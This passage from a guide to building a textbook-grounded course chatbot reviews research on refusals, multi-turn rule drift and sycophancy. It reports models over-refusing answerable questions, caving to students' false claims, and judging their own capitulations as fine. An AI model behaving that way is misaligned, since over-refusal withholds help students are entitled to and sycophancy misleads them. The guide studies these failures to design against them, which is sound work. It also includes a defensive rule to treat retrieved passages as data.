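| Missing information | "How much cash should a firm hold?" | Page 212 gives a benefit and a drawback but no amount | Refuse, and report what the page does contain |
| False premise | "Why does cash guarantee survival?" | Page 212 supports only a weaker claim | Correct the premise and cite the page |
| Ambiguity | "What does the book say about cash returns?" | "Returns" could mean what cash earns (p. 212) or cash that firms return to shareholders (p. 340) | Ask which one the student means |
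| Contradiction in the text | "Does cash earn a good return?" | Page 212 calls the return low, and the slide calls it competitive | Give both statements with their sources, and suggest asking the lecturer |
| Wrong level of detail | "What do European firms earn on their cash, on average?" | The book has figures for two firms only | Give the two figures without estimating an average for Europe |
| Request for opinion | "Which of the two firms has wiser managers?" | Figures on cash can't settle this | Give the relevant facts and leave the judgement to the student |

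A fixed message such as "The course text does not cover this question" suits missing information but is a poor reply to most other questions the assistant cannot answer. The instructor in the Madrid class asked an ambiguous question, got no useful answer, and suggested that the assistant request more details first. *Design and Evaluation of a RAG-Based Educational Assistant Grounded in Course Materials* gives the example of a student who asks how to install a tool. The assistant could ask which operating system the student uses.

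A chatbot can also reject a true premise. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models with questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, but some questions were about items that editors added to the wiki later. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and answered zero. The armour exists and gives four points. Such denials made up 13.8 per cent of the replies to unanswerable questions when the models had the results of one search.

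The same could happen in a course. If a lecturer introduces a new ratio on Monday but doesn't upload the slides until Friday, the chatbot won't have them when a student asks about the ratio on Tuesday. It should not tell the student that no such ratio exists, but it can safely say that the passages don't mention it.

### Is the answer missing, or did the search miss it?

When the retrieved passages don't contain an answer, the model has no way to determine whether the textbook lacks it or the search missed it, so some refusals will be wrong. The Minecraft wiki contained the answers to 700 of the questions in DeclineCraft, and the search put the right passage among its top five for 91.0 per cent of them. If a course chatbot's search does equally well, and students ask 1,000 questions, of which the textbook answers 900, the search will miss the right passage for 81 of the 900.

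If the model refuses always and only when it lacks the right passage, it will refuse 181 questions: the 100 that the book doesn't answer and the 81 for which the search missed the passage. It will have followed its instructions, but the sentence "The textbook doesn't cover this" will be false in 45 per cent of its refusals. The real share would probably be a little lower, since a second passage sometimes contains the same fact.

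"I couldn't find this in the passages I searched" is true whether the book lacks the answer or the search missed it. Saying that the book doesn't answer the question is justified only if the model had the whole text in its context or a person has checked the book. Before refusing, the program can look up the question's main terms in the book's index, as Stan does for thermodynamics, and give the student the pages listed there.

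### Telling the model to refuse

The simplest way to get refusals is to ask for them in the system prompt. The Madrid assistant uses only this method, and one student saw it answer questions related to the subject but not covered in the notes.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured the effect of telling three small open models to refuse if the passages they were given didn't contain enough information. The test used 1,000 general questions and no course material. Every version of the prompt told the models to answer only from the passages, and one version added the instruction to refuse.

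When the passages lacked the answer, the added rule almost eliminated cases where the models answered anyway. Without the rule, two of the models answered fewer than 4 per cent of these questions and the third answered up to 26.7 per cent. No model answered more than 1 per cent once the rule was added. The first two may have done so well without it because the output format required every reply to include a field marked "answer" or "abstain", which made refusal an explicit option. A course chatbot could use the same format, with the program showing the student only the text of the reply.

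The rule also made the models refuse more questions that they should have answered. When the passages contained the answer, the share of questions they answered fell from 91.7 to 79.3 per cent. Of the answers lost, 45.8 per cent had been right and the rest had been wrong. Asking the models to reason first about whether the passages were sufficient made little further difference.

A rule like this makes the model check whether the passages contain enough to answer the question, but not whether they are true. In another part of the test, Setiawan changed a name in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer. The models with the refusal rule still answered 41.6 per cent of these questions, and most of their answers repeated the false name. A chatbot with a refusal rule can therefore still pass on a textbook's misprint.

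### Setting a minimum search score

A program can refuse without asking the model at all, as CourseChat does with its minimum relevance score. The method is cheap, and the same question always gets the same result. These invented similarity scores show why it can't do the whole job:

| Question | Similarity to page 212 | Result with a minimum of 0.50 | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How much cash should a firm hold?" | 0.74 | The page goes to the model | No, it lacks the answer |
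| "What does holding cash help with?" | 0.72 | The page goes to the model | Yes |
| "Why do companies keep money in the bank?" | 0.47 | The program refuses | No, the page has the answer |
| "Who won the World Cup?" | 0.08 | The program refuses | Yes |

No minimum would sort these four questions correctly, because the question with the highest score is one that the page doesn't answer.

DeclineCraft's questions were hard for a similar reason. Each began with a short story about a player, which a model had written from older wiki pages. For 71.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one of the passages used to write the story, which was relevant but did not contain the answer. When Thakur and colleagues removed the stories, the share of correct refusals rose for all ten models they tried, from an average of 50.9 per cent to 57.4 per cent. Students often describe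 their situation before they ask something, so a test that uses only short, bare questions will probably overstate how well a chatbot refuses.

A low minimum similarity score is still useful for screening out questions that have nothing to do with the course. A developer should set it by scoring real course questions, since a value that works with one embedding model may be far too high or too low for another.

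### Checking the draft before the student sees it

A program can also let the model write an answer and then check it. An early example is Jill Watson, a teaching assistant for online courses at Georgia Tech, which Taneja, Maiti and colleagues (2024), in *Jill Watson*, built on GPT-3.5. It handles a question about the course material like this:

1. The program finds the 20 best passages and sorts them into four batches of five.
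2. The model drafts a reply from the first batch. Its instructions are to use only those passages, cite the document and page, and say that it doesn't know if they lack the answer.
3. A second request to the model classifies the draft as an answer or a refusal. After a refusal, the program tries the next batch.
4. When a draft contains an answer, a third request asks whether the five passages logically imply it. This is an entailment check.
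5. If the draft passes, the student sees it as it is. If it fails, the student sees it with a warning that confidence is low and advice to check it.
6. If all four batches lead to a refusal, the student gets a refusal.

Four students wrote 150 test questions from the syllabus, e-book and video transcripts of a course on AI, and deliberately included some that the material didn't answer. Human markers passed 76.7 per cent of Jill Watson's replies. They passed 31.3 per cent of the replies from OpenAI Assistants, a service that answered from uploaded files using the same model, and 26.0 per cent of those from an older Jill Watson that looked up answers in a database. The markers considered two of Jill Watson's failed replies (5.7 per cent) potentially harmful to students, compared with 17 of the failed replies from OpenAI Assistants (16.5 per cent).

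The search may account for most of this result. Taneja and colleagues cleaned up each passage, stored a summary beside it and searched both, and they believe this helped. They give no separate score for the unanswerable questions and didn't test the system without the entailment check. The first version that students used had no warning, so the trial doesn't show how students would react to one.

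The entailment check can catch a claim that the model added from its own knowledge, but not an accurate sentence that doesn't answer the question. A developer can add a second check for whether the response answers the question.

A warning also leaves the student to decide whether to trust the unsupported sentences, and the student may know too little to judge. For a chatbot that must keep to the text, it seems better to remove those sentences, and to refuse if nothing useful is left.

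Checks that compare the draft with the model's own knowledge are a poor choice for a course. Setiawan tried two. In one, the model answered the question again without any passages, and the program refused if the two answers differed. In the other, a separate model looked for contradictions between the passages and the answer given without them. Both made the models much less likely to answer from a false passage, but even when the passages were sound, they discarded 50 and 31 per cent of the models' correct answers. They would do most damage where the lecturer's definition differs from the usual one. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much. In Muhamed and colleagues' test, Claude 4 Sonnet rated its own reliability most accurately, yet it was right only 68.5 per cent of the time when it reported the highest level of confidence.

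### More searching can lead to fewer correct refusals

Jill Watson's batches are meant to help the model find answers that rank sixth or lower in the search results. They also give it up to four chances to answer a question that it should refuse. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the model wrongly finds an answer in 10 per cent of batches that contain none, and that these errors are independent. Over four batches, the chance that it fails to refuse is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

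In DeclineCraft, Thakur and colleagues found a similar effect in newer models. With no search, the models correctly declined to answer 17.1 per cent of the unanswerable questions. With one search for five passages, this rose to 56.4 per cent. When the models could request up to two more searches if they judged the passages insufficient, it fell to 46.4 per cent. Accuracy on the answerable questions barely rose with the extra searches, from 68.5 to 69.3 per cent.

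In one case, GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, correctly stated after its first search that it had no information about a creature called a Sulfur Cube. It then searched further, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. A course chatbot could similarly answer a question about one ratio from a passage about another with a similar name.

Improving the search can make models worse at refusing questions the text does not answer. Across 12 models, adding a step that rewrote the question and another that reranked the passages lowered correct refusals from 54.7 to 49.8 per cent on average, while accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly. Correct refusals fell for all 12 models, though for most of them the drop was too small to be certain. This is probably because a better search returns passages closer to the topic, and models are more likely to answer from those.

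A developer might therefore have the program run a second search when the first leads to a refusal. The refusal can then list the best pages for the student to read, without the model being asked to answer from them.

### How often models refuse correctly

RefusalBench, published in October 2025, is a large test of when models refuse to answer from a supplied text. Muhamed and colleagues started with 100 questions that leading models could answer from one passage, and another 100 that the models could answer from a set of ten. They wrote 176 instructions for altering a question or its passages, for example by adding a contradictory figure or removing a necessary fact. Four language models made the alterations, and an altered question entered the test only if all four approved it.

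Mild alterations left the question answerable, and the rest made it unanswerable. The researchers tested more than 30 models on about 1,600 altered questions that came with one passage and 1,500 that came with several. For each question, the model had to answer or give a code for one of the six reasons for refusing. The test did not involve students or course materials.

Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy with one passage, at 73.0 per cent, but dropped to 36.1 per cent with several. DeepSeek-R1 did best with several passages, at 47.4 per cent. The scores with several passages are more relevant to a chatbot that retrieves five or eight. A refusal counted only if it gave the right reason, so a model that reported missing information when two passages contradicted each other got no credit, although it had avoided a false answer.

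The share of missed refusals is therefore lower than these scores suggest. With one passage, GPT-4o missed only 4.3 per cent of the refusals it should have made, but only by refusing 62.8 per cent of the answerable questions too. (The paper also reports that GPT-4o refused 88.4 per cent of unanswerable questions, which would mean it missed about 12 per cent.) OpenAI's o4-mini refused 17.8 per cent of the answerable questions and missed 21.5 per cent of the necessary refusals. The Claude models were in between, refusing 32 to 42 per cent of the answerable questions and missing about 11 per cent of the necessary refusals.

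The models were most reliable at identifying missing information and least reliable at identifying a wrong level of detail, where no model scored above 31.1 per cent. Part of the gap comes from a tendency to choose "missing information" whatever the problem was. GPT-4o scored 98.2 per cent on questions with missing information and below 52 per cent on every other type. A chatbot with this tendency would tell a student that the book doesn't cover cash returns when it only needed to ask which kind the student meant.

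Questions with several steps also cause trouble. A student might ask, "How much return does a firm give up by holding the recommended amount of cash?" The textbook recommends no amount, but the calculation is easy once there is one, so a model may supply its own figure and answer the question.

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 889 questions of this kind for *HopRefusalBench*, each with two to five steps, one of which couldn't be completed. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, first without search and then with up to eight searches of Wikipedia. A response counted as correct if the model refused for the right reason, corrected the premise or asked for clarification. With search, the best model, Qwen3.5-397B, responded correctly to 42.9 per cent of the questions, Claude Sonnet 5 to 26.8 per cent and GPT-5.4 to 25.2 per cent. GPT-5.4 answered 72.7 per cent as if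 nothing were wrong with them. Others, such as Qwen3.6-27B, often used up all their searches without replying.

Search again did more harm than good. Depending on the model, it overturned 20.4 to 67.3 per cent of the responses that were correct without it and corrected only 4.2 to 16.9 per cent of those that were wrong. The best model handled 55.4 per cent of questions correctly when the last step was faulty, but only about 30 per cent when the first or a middle step was. In the question about the recommended amount of cash, the faulty step comes first.

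All ten models did best on questions with false premises, which a search result can directly contradict. They did worst on questions that left out a necessary detail, getting only 1.2 to 11.6 per cent right. They tended to fill in the detail when they should have asked the user for it. This agrees with the Madrid instructor's experience that ambiguous questions need special treatment.

Xie and colleagues gave the models in HopRefusalBench no instruction to refuse, so the figures show the models' habits without a refusal rule and are not forecasts for a course chatbot. The benchmark also had no answerable questions, so a chatbot that refused everything for the right reason would have scored 100 per cent. It is encouraging that when the models did decline to answer, they gave the right reason in 85 to 98 per cent of cases. They could explain the problem in their own words, and mostly failed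 by answering when they should have declined.

A newer or larger model won't necessarily refuse better. In DeclineCraft, larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was clearly related to how often a model acknowledged missing information. When models had search results, reasoning at length before replying made no consistent difference. None of the three tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so a developer using either model has to measure its refusals on the course's own questions.

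### A cautious and a bolder chatbot

Suppose students ask 1,000 questions, and the textbook answers 900 of them. A cautious chatbot with roughly GPT-4o's rates from RefusalBench (60 per cent false refusals and 4.3 per cent missed refusals) would refuse 540 questions that the book answers and wrongly answer about four that it doesn't. A hypothetical bolder chatbot, with 5 per cent false refusals and 30 per cent missed refusals, would refuse 45 and wrongly answer 30.

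The cautious chatbot's answers are more dependable, because only about 1 per cent of them are to questions it should have refused, compared with 3 per cent for the bolder one. But a student can learn almost nothing from the cautious chatbot's refusals, since only 96 of the 636 are justified, compared with 70 of the bolder chatbot's 115.

The choice between them depends on how much worse one error is than the other. The cautious chatbot makes 495 more false refusals and avoids about 26 missed ones, so it is the better choice only if a missed refusal does more than 19 times as much harm as a false one. That might be true for a question about drug doses in a nursing course, but it's hard to believe for a question about cash, where a student who gets too many refusals can turn to an ordinary chatbot.

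GPT-4o's refusal rate of 62.8 per cent probably overstates how often such a model would refuse ordinary questions. Muhamed and colleagues measured it on questions they had altered to look doubtful but kept answerable, and students' questions are usually easier. Their prompt may also have raised the rate. When Thakur and colleagues used the same prompt with their own questions, models declined many whose answers were in the wiki.

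DeclineCraft's answerable questions had no such alterations. This table applies the rates of four models from that test, each with one search, to the same 1,000 questions:

| Chatbot | False refusals (of 900) | Missed refusals (of 100) | Share of refusals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, from RefusalBench | 540 | 4 | 15% |
| Bolder, invented | 45 | 30 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning | 192 | 12 | 31% |
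| Gemma 4 31B, without extended reasoning | 39 | 17 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 29 | 62% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 5 | 87 | 71% |

For these four models, the missed refusals include replies that wrongly denied the premise. Gemini 3 Flash's results almost match those of the invented bolder chatbot. Gemma 4 31B does better on both types of error, which suggests that choosing a good model can reduce both. But Gemma also helped select the test questions, which probably improved its result. The models could use their own knowledge, so a chatbot with a strict text-only rule would probably refuse more often.

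Training a model to refuse doesn't remove the trade-off. After researchers trained one small model to do this, it correctly refused 89.3 per cent of DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions, up from 35.7 per cent, but it attempted only 43.6 per cent of the answerable ones.

The balance also depends on what students ask. If the textbook answered all 1,000 questions, every refusal would be an error. The cautious chatbot makes fewer total errors than the bolder one only when more than two-thirds of the questions are unanswerable, and a share that high would suggest that the course text needs more material.

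### Wording a useful refusal

Some refusals will always be wrong, so each one should give the student a next step. One of the Madrid students pointed out that an unexpected technical error could halt a practical exercise if the notes didn't cover it. A bare "I don't know" wouldn't help the student get past the error.

Jill Watson gave a better refusal when a student asked how the first homework would be graded. It replied that the grading rubric "is not provided in the context" and recommended checking the course's online system or asking the instructor. The advice is good, but "context" is a developer's word that few students will understand.

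For the question "How much cash should a firm hold?", a refusal might read like this:

> I couldn't find a recommended amount of cash in the textbook passages I searched. According to page 212, holding more cash makes it easier for a firm to meet its debts when credit is scarce, but cash earns a low return. You could read the pages around 212 or look up "cash" in the index. If you need an amount for an assignment, your lecturer could tell you which method to use.

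The first sentence describes the search and makes no claim about the whole book. The second paragraph gives the student something to work with, and its claims need the same checks as any other answer. A model that has just listed a benefit and a drawback may go on to recommend "a moderate amount", so the system prompt should forbid such conclusions.

When the chatbot refuses a question, ordinary code should supply the places to look and the person to ask, as with citations, so that the model doesn't invent them. For example, the developer can store the lecturer's office hours or the address of the course forum.

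The instructions for the finance chatbot could cover the other types of question too:

If the passages don't contain the answer, the chatbot should say that it couldn't find it in the passages it searched. It can then give up to two related facts with their page numbers, but should draw no conclusion from them. If the passages answer only part of the question, it should answer that part and name the part that is missing. If they never mention something in the question, it should say so without claiming that it doesn't exist. If they contradict an assumption in the question, it should correct the assumption and cite the page. If two passages disagree, it should report both with their sources. If the question could mean two different things, it should ask the student which one they mean. If the student asks for an opinion, it should give the relevant facts and let the student decide.

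The sixth instruction should prevent some false refusals, since a student who asks about both the benefits of cash and the right amount to hold can at least be told the benefits. The fourth could become a nuisance if the chatbot asks for clarification when the meaning is obvious. A developer should test the full list of instructions on questions that the textbook does answer, because in Setiawan's test adding even one sentence about refusing reduced the number of correct answers the models gave.

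## Keeping the rules in force through a conversation

A chatbot that cites and refuses correctly when students ask single questions can still fail in a conversation. Follow-up messages often make no sense by themselves, so they make poor search queries. The context also fills with the student's objections and the chatbot's earlier replies, some of them wrong. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports scores for replies to real patients' questions and follow-ups, with no course material. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 points out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the third, though the later questions may have been harder. In *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval systems on conversations written by people, and even the leading models of the time struggled.

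### Turning a follow-up into a full question

Suppose a student asks "What does holding cash help with?", gets the answer from page 212 of the invented finance textbook, and then writes "Can you show me that with numbers?" The second message doesn't mention cash, debts or credit. A search for it will probably return pages that are full of figures, such as a table of exchange rates, and the chatbot will either refuse or explain exchange rates. The program can prevent this by rewriting the message before it searches:

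1. The program decides whether the message is a follow-up, a new question or small talk. CourseChat applies fixed rules to the obvious cases and asks the model to classify the rest.
2. It looks through the recent messages for what "that" refers to, which is the statement that holding cash helps a firm meet its debts when credit is scarce.
3. It writes a full question for the search: "How does holding cash help a firm meet its debts when credit is scarce?"
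4. The search finds page 212 again.
5. The model receives the passages, the recent messages and the student's original words, so it still has the request for numbers.
6. It writes an example with invented numbers and labels it as not from the textbook.

Some follow-ups have two possible meanings. If the chatbot has just explained that cash makes debts easier to meet but earns a low return, "Why is that?" could refer to either point. In such cases, CourseChat asks the student a short question to clarify. It also keeps the topic through small talk, so a student can write "thanks" and then carry on.

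To test this rewriting, Shapiro and Lindemann prepared 20 dialogues for each of CourseChat's six courses and replayed them through the system. Each set contained 80 student messages, 60 of them follow-ups. The share of follow-ups that kept to the intended topic rose from between 23 and 52 per cent, depending on the course, to between 90 and 100 per cent. Over all six courses, the total rose from 127 of 360 follow-ups to 346, with the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, writing the answers. The comparison is slightly uneven, because for five of the courses the earlier figure comes from a test of the old rewriting step alone, not of the whole chatbot. The developers also worked repeatedly with the same dialogues, so the system may do less well on real students' follow-ups.

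In the run with five courses, 93 of the 400 messages still led to no usable passage. Twelve of these were correct refusals, because the dialogue had strayed outside the module to which the instructor had restricted the chatbot. Fifteen were follow-ups to quiz questions. The other 66 covered 24 topics. When the researchers searched for those topics in plainer terms, they found passages on 19 that the original search wording had missed. The remaining five needed a closer look at the course files or the index. Adding search terms from the student's question found passages for 11 of the 24 original questions without lowering the minimum relevance score.

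The replay checked only whether a follow-up kept its subject, so it doesn't show that the answers were correct. A reply on the right subject can still contradict the passage it cites.

A simpler method is to search with all the student's messages joined together. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, compared this with searching with only the latest one. They split 750 general questions, each requiring facts from several passages, into clues such as that a series "was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". A simulated user then revealed the clues one at a time to ten models. Compared with asking the full question at once, answer scores fell by 11.7 per cent on average when the search used all the messages and by 16.3 per cent when it used only the latest. The models got several attempts in each conversation and kept their best score, so the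 real losses are probably larger. Keyword search was the exception and did better with the latest message alone.

Better search would not have recovered the whole loss. Even when the search found all the necessary passages for both versions of a question, the conversation scored 11.6 points lower out of 100, so the models often failed to combine evidence that had arrived in pieces. Results also varied more between runs. When the simulated user restated all the earlier clues, some search methods recovered the full loss and others part of it. A course chatbot could do something similar by giving the model the rewritten question alongside the student's own words, though Handa and Azad didn't test a rewriting step like CourseChat's.

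### When an earlier answer was wrong

Suppose a student asks, "Why does cash guarantee survival?" and the chatbot wrongly agrees that it does, citing page 212. The student then asks, "So would it get a firm through a price war?" The false claim is now in the context, and its citation makes it look as well supported as the page itself, so the model may well base its next answer on it.

The rewriting step can spread the error too. If it produces "Does the survival that cash guarantees extend to price wars?", the false claim reaches the model a second time as part of the question. A safer rewrite takes only the topic from the earlier reply: "How does holding cash affect a firm in a price war?"

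Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, measured how often this kind of carry-over happens. They had GPT-5.2 write replies at 729 points in 150 real conversations with ChatGPT, and used a second model to look for faults that came from earlier replies. The second model found such faults in 14.3 per cent of the replies and 39 per cent of the conversations. In 27 cases GPT-5.2 repeated or relied on a false claim from an earlier reply. More often it kept to an earlier reply's approach after the user had asked for something else.

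The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 try again. All 96 cases of the three most common faults disappeared. A few might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway, but the result suggests that the content of earlier replies causes these faults, rather than the length of the conversation alone. The conversations covered many subjects, including education, but didn't involve a supplied text.

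A grounded chatbot should therefore use earlier replies to work out what a question means, but not as evidence for the answer. CourseChat follows this principle and searches the course material again for each new question about content, but this doesn't guarantee that it will correct earlier mistakes. In the twelve stored test cases from its business courses, Llama 3.1 8B failed to correct an earlier mistake about pricing, even though it had the relevant passages. The larger candidate model corrected earlier mistakes about pricing and accounting, but failed to follow a student's reference to a previous example.

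Deleting all the earlier replies would cause more failures of the second kind. Take the invented firm that has to repay 80,000 euros. If the student asks "What if it had only 50,000 in cash?", no passage in the book contains the debt. The model has to read it in its own earlier reply to calculate that the firm is 30,000 euros short. The instruction could be worded like this:

> Use earlier messages to work out what the student is asking. Take claims about finance only from the passages supplied with this message. If an earlier reply conflicts with those passages, tell the student and correct it. You may continue an invented example, but say again that it is not from the textbook.

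The program should also give every new passage a new number. If "passage 1" is page 212 in one reply and page 340 in the next, an old marker in the conversation can lead the model to cite the wrong page.

### How rules weaken over many turns

The system prompt stays in the context throughout a conversation, but its share of the context shrinks as the conversation grows. A 200-word prompt is a fifth of a 1,000-word context and a fiftieth of a 10,000-word one. The chatbot's earlier replies also act as examples, so giving one rule of thumb without a citation makes another uncited claim more likely. *IHDec* (2026) reports that a model trained to put system instructions first followed them less reliably in longer conversations, and least reliably when the user had contradicted them twice.

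In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in 50-turn conversations. A simulated user stated one or more rules about style or format, such as avoiding pronouns, and then asked everyday questions. With one rule given at the start, the share of replies that followed it fell by an average of 26 per cent between the first turn and the last. With three rules from the start, the share that followed all of them fell by 38 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12 per cent with one rule, but with three its accuracy ended below 60 per cent. A grounded chatbot usually has at least three rules, though they are in the system prompt, which models may follow more faithfully than a user's request.

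Even in shorter conversations, a small model can become less reliable at following rules. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, the model that CourseChat uses, with a simulated user who added, changed or withdrew rules during the conversation. The model followed 89 per cent of the current rules in its first reply and 65 per cent in its eighth. The rule changes probably account for part of this drop, since the model sometimes kept following rules that the user had withdrawn.

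The closest evidence from tutoring is *MMTutorBench* (2025), a test of mathematics tutoring that followed GPT-5 into the second and third turns. The model understood the student's problem at least as well as before, but became more likely to give away the solution when it should have offered a hint. None of these tests included a rule to answer only from a supplied text. A citation rule resembles the format rules in the experiments, so it may weaken in a similar way. Missing citations are easy to notice, but if the text-only rule weakens, the replies may look the same as before.

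### When the student insists

Students also argue. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested this in short simulated tutoring dialogues across six subjects. The student stated a misconception, the model replied, and the student pressed it to agree. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave way in about 14 per cent of cases, but to different kinds of pressure:

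| How the student pressed the model | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed to authority ("my notes say I'm right") | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked to be spared embarrassment ("please don't tell me I'm wrong") | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Used real technical terms from a more advanced context | 7.7% | 17.9% |

In economics, GPT-5.2 gave way to 28.6 per cent of the students who asked to be spared. How confident the student sounded made little difference. The dialogues came from a language model and templates, and the tutors had no supplied text, so these rates don't predict how a course chatbot will behave. The rates may also be too low, because people checked 98 replies that both judge models had passed and found ten in which the tutor had given way.

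An appeal to notes is hard for a grounded chatbot to handle because the student may be right. The lecturer may have corrected the textbook in class, or the notes may be newer than the stored text. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge the argument that a tutor should sometimes defer to the course's conventions, and they count a reply as a failure only if it endorses or blurs a misconception under pressure. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) uses the term "stubbornness" for the opposite failure, keeping an answer that the supplied context contradicts. The chatbot should therefore change its answer when the text supports the change, regardless of the student's tone.

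If a student writes "My notes say cash guarantees survival, please just confirm it", a good reply might be:

> I can't confirm that from the textbook passages I have. Page 212 makes the weaker claim that a firm with more cash can meet its debts more easily when credit is scarce. Your notes may come from a lecture that isn't in my material. If you paste the sentence here, we can compare the two, and your lecturer can settle any difference.

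Having the right page in the context helps a model resist, but not reliably. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, gave 19 small and medium-sized models 770 claims from American climate reports. Each model had to choose how confident the reports' experts were in a claim, on a scale of four levels, while the user insisted on a wrong level. This table shows the share of right answers when the user said that other researchers agreed with them:

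| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 28.3% | 4.3% |
| The claim and the evidence for it | 24.0% | 38.1% |
| The same, plus gaps in the research | 19.4% | 35.8% |
| The same, plus the experts' explanation of their confidence | 49.6% | 58.6% |

Both models did best when the text explained the experts' conclusion, but even then they were wrong in more than 40 per cent of cases. Llama did worse with evidence and open questions but no conclusion than with no evidence at all. A course chatbot could have the same problem if it retrieves a passage that ends with the objections to a theory, while the author's verdict is on the next page. This is another reason to retrieve neighbouring pages. The test involved no students, no current large models and only one message from the user.

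A model is more likely to change its answer when the student states a wrong one than when the student only expresses doubt. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "Are you sure?" made models change 4 to 11 per cent of their answers, while an explicit false claim changed 15 to 34 per cent. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), when the answer is a short fact, almost all of the effect comes from the wrong answer the user states and very little from the disagreement. Once the wrong answer is in the context, the model is more likely to repeat it. The program can at least keep it out of the search by rewriting "No, cash earns a high return" as "What return does cash earn?"

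*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) summarizes Arvin's earlier simulation of students, in which wrong suggestions from the student made models' answers less accurate, especially those of smaller models. The paper's own test, on scientific results, uses a message that a developer could copy, in which the user says that a teaching assistant has found something wrong but doesn't say what. A good reply asks what the teaching assistant found.

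Large models resist for longer, but most eventually give way. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a mistaken user who made a new argument in every message, for up to 25 turns. On 100 questions with a false premise, GPT-5.6 Terra had accepted the premise in 25 per cent of conversations by the fifth turn and in 65 per cent by the last. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 42 to 74 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 51 to 97. (These figures include the 2 to 6 per cent of questions on which the models' first answers already lacked the correct fact.) Emotional appeals were the most effective, with 44 per cent of them weakening the model's position, compared with 20 per cent of appeals to logic.

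Few students will argue for 25 turns, and the models in this test had neither a supplied text nor an instruction about disagreement. The five-turn figures are more relevant to a classroom. For models that show their reasoning, Tang and colleagues also checked whether it still contained the correct fact at the moment they gave way. It did in half of Claude Sonnet 5's cases and in 83 per cent of Gemini's. Putting the right page in front of a model again may not help much if it already has the fact and agrees with the user anyway. An instruction about what to do in a disagreement might help more:

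> If the student disagrees, check the passages again. Change your answer only if you can quote words that support the change. Otherwise, give the page, explain the difference kindly and suggest asking the lecturer.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

Searching again for each new question gives the model current evidence, but the rewriting and the search take time. In CourseChat's first course, the median time for a complete answer rose from 4.9 to 5.8 seconds after the change. A new search can also drop a page that the conversation still needs. In Handa and Azad's experiment, the final search found 43 per cent of the necessary passages on average when it used only the latest message, while all the searches in a conversation together found 61 per cent. A developer could keep the passages cited in the last reply and add the new ones, but this makes the context longer and may keep an irrelevant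 page in it after the student changes the subject.

Repeating 200 tokens of rules just before each new question adds only about 0.2 cents per message at GPT-6 Astra's price. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) also favours giving a tutor its teaching instructions at every turn. When Varshney and Yadav supplied the current rules with each message, Llama 3.1 8B followed 87.7 per cent of them, up from 79.9 per cent, but still broke about one in eight.

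The program should repeat the rules instead of leaving the model to do it. When Varshney and Yadav asked Llama to write its own list of the rules before each answer, the share of rules it followed dropped from 79 to 59 per cent, and its list was almost never right. The program's list should also leave out rules that no longer apply. Llama followed 38 per cent of withdrawn rules when the list named them under a heading with an instruction not to follow them, compared with 13 per cent when it got no list. If a student asks for short answers and later wants longer ones, the program should delete the old request rather than add "ignore the request for short answers". Supplied documents can contain instructions, so the repeated rules should include one to treat everything in a passage as material to read and never as a command.

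Shortening the conversation history removes some old mistakes and saves money. Huang and colleagues compared several ways of doing it. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, or keeping only the last exchange, often gave answers at least as good as those with the full history, using about an eighth of the context. Keeping the user's messages but none of the replies made the answers slightly worse, and deleting the whole history made them much worse. These were ordinary conversations, in which more than a third of the later messages could stand alone. A student working through a long calculation depends more on earlier steps. A summary can also preserve an error while losing its context, as in "Explained that cash guarantees survival."

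The last safeguard is to check each reply before the student sees it, as Jill Watson's entailment check does. The checker should probably receive the draft, the rewritten question and the current passages, but not the student's arguments, so that the same pressure can't sway it. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* recommends giving the checker written criteria, comparing its judgements with human ones, and preferring to revise a faulty reply rather than block it. The choice of checker also matters. In Kasneci and Kasneci's test, GPT-5.2 as a judge missed all 322 of its own replies that the final scoring counted as giving way, and 200 of Claude's 210. Claude missed only four of its own. Each check needs another request to a model, and the student has to wait for the finished reply instead of reading it as the model writes. A developer who can't accept that delay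 for every message could check only the replies that follow a disagreement, since that is when the chatbot is most likely to give up a correct answer.

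## Testing the chatbot before students use it

A developer can find many of these failures before students do by testing the chatbot on a fixed set of questions for which a teacher has already decided the right replies. Rerunning the set after changing the model or system prompt also shows which answers got better and which got worse.

### Collecting the questions

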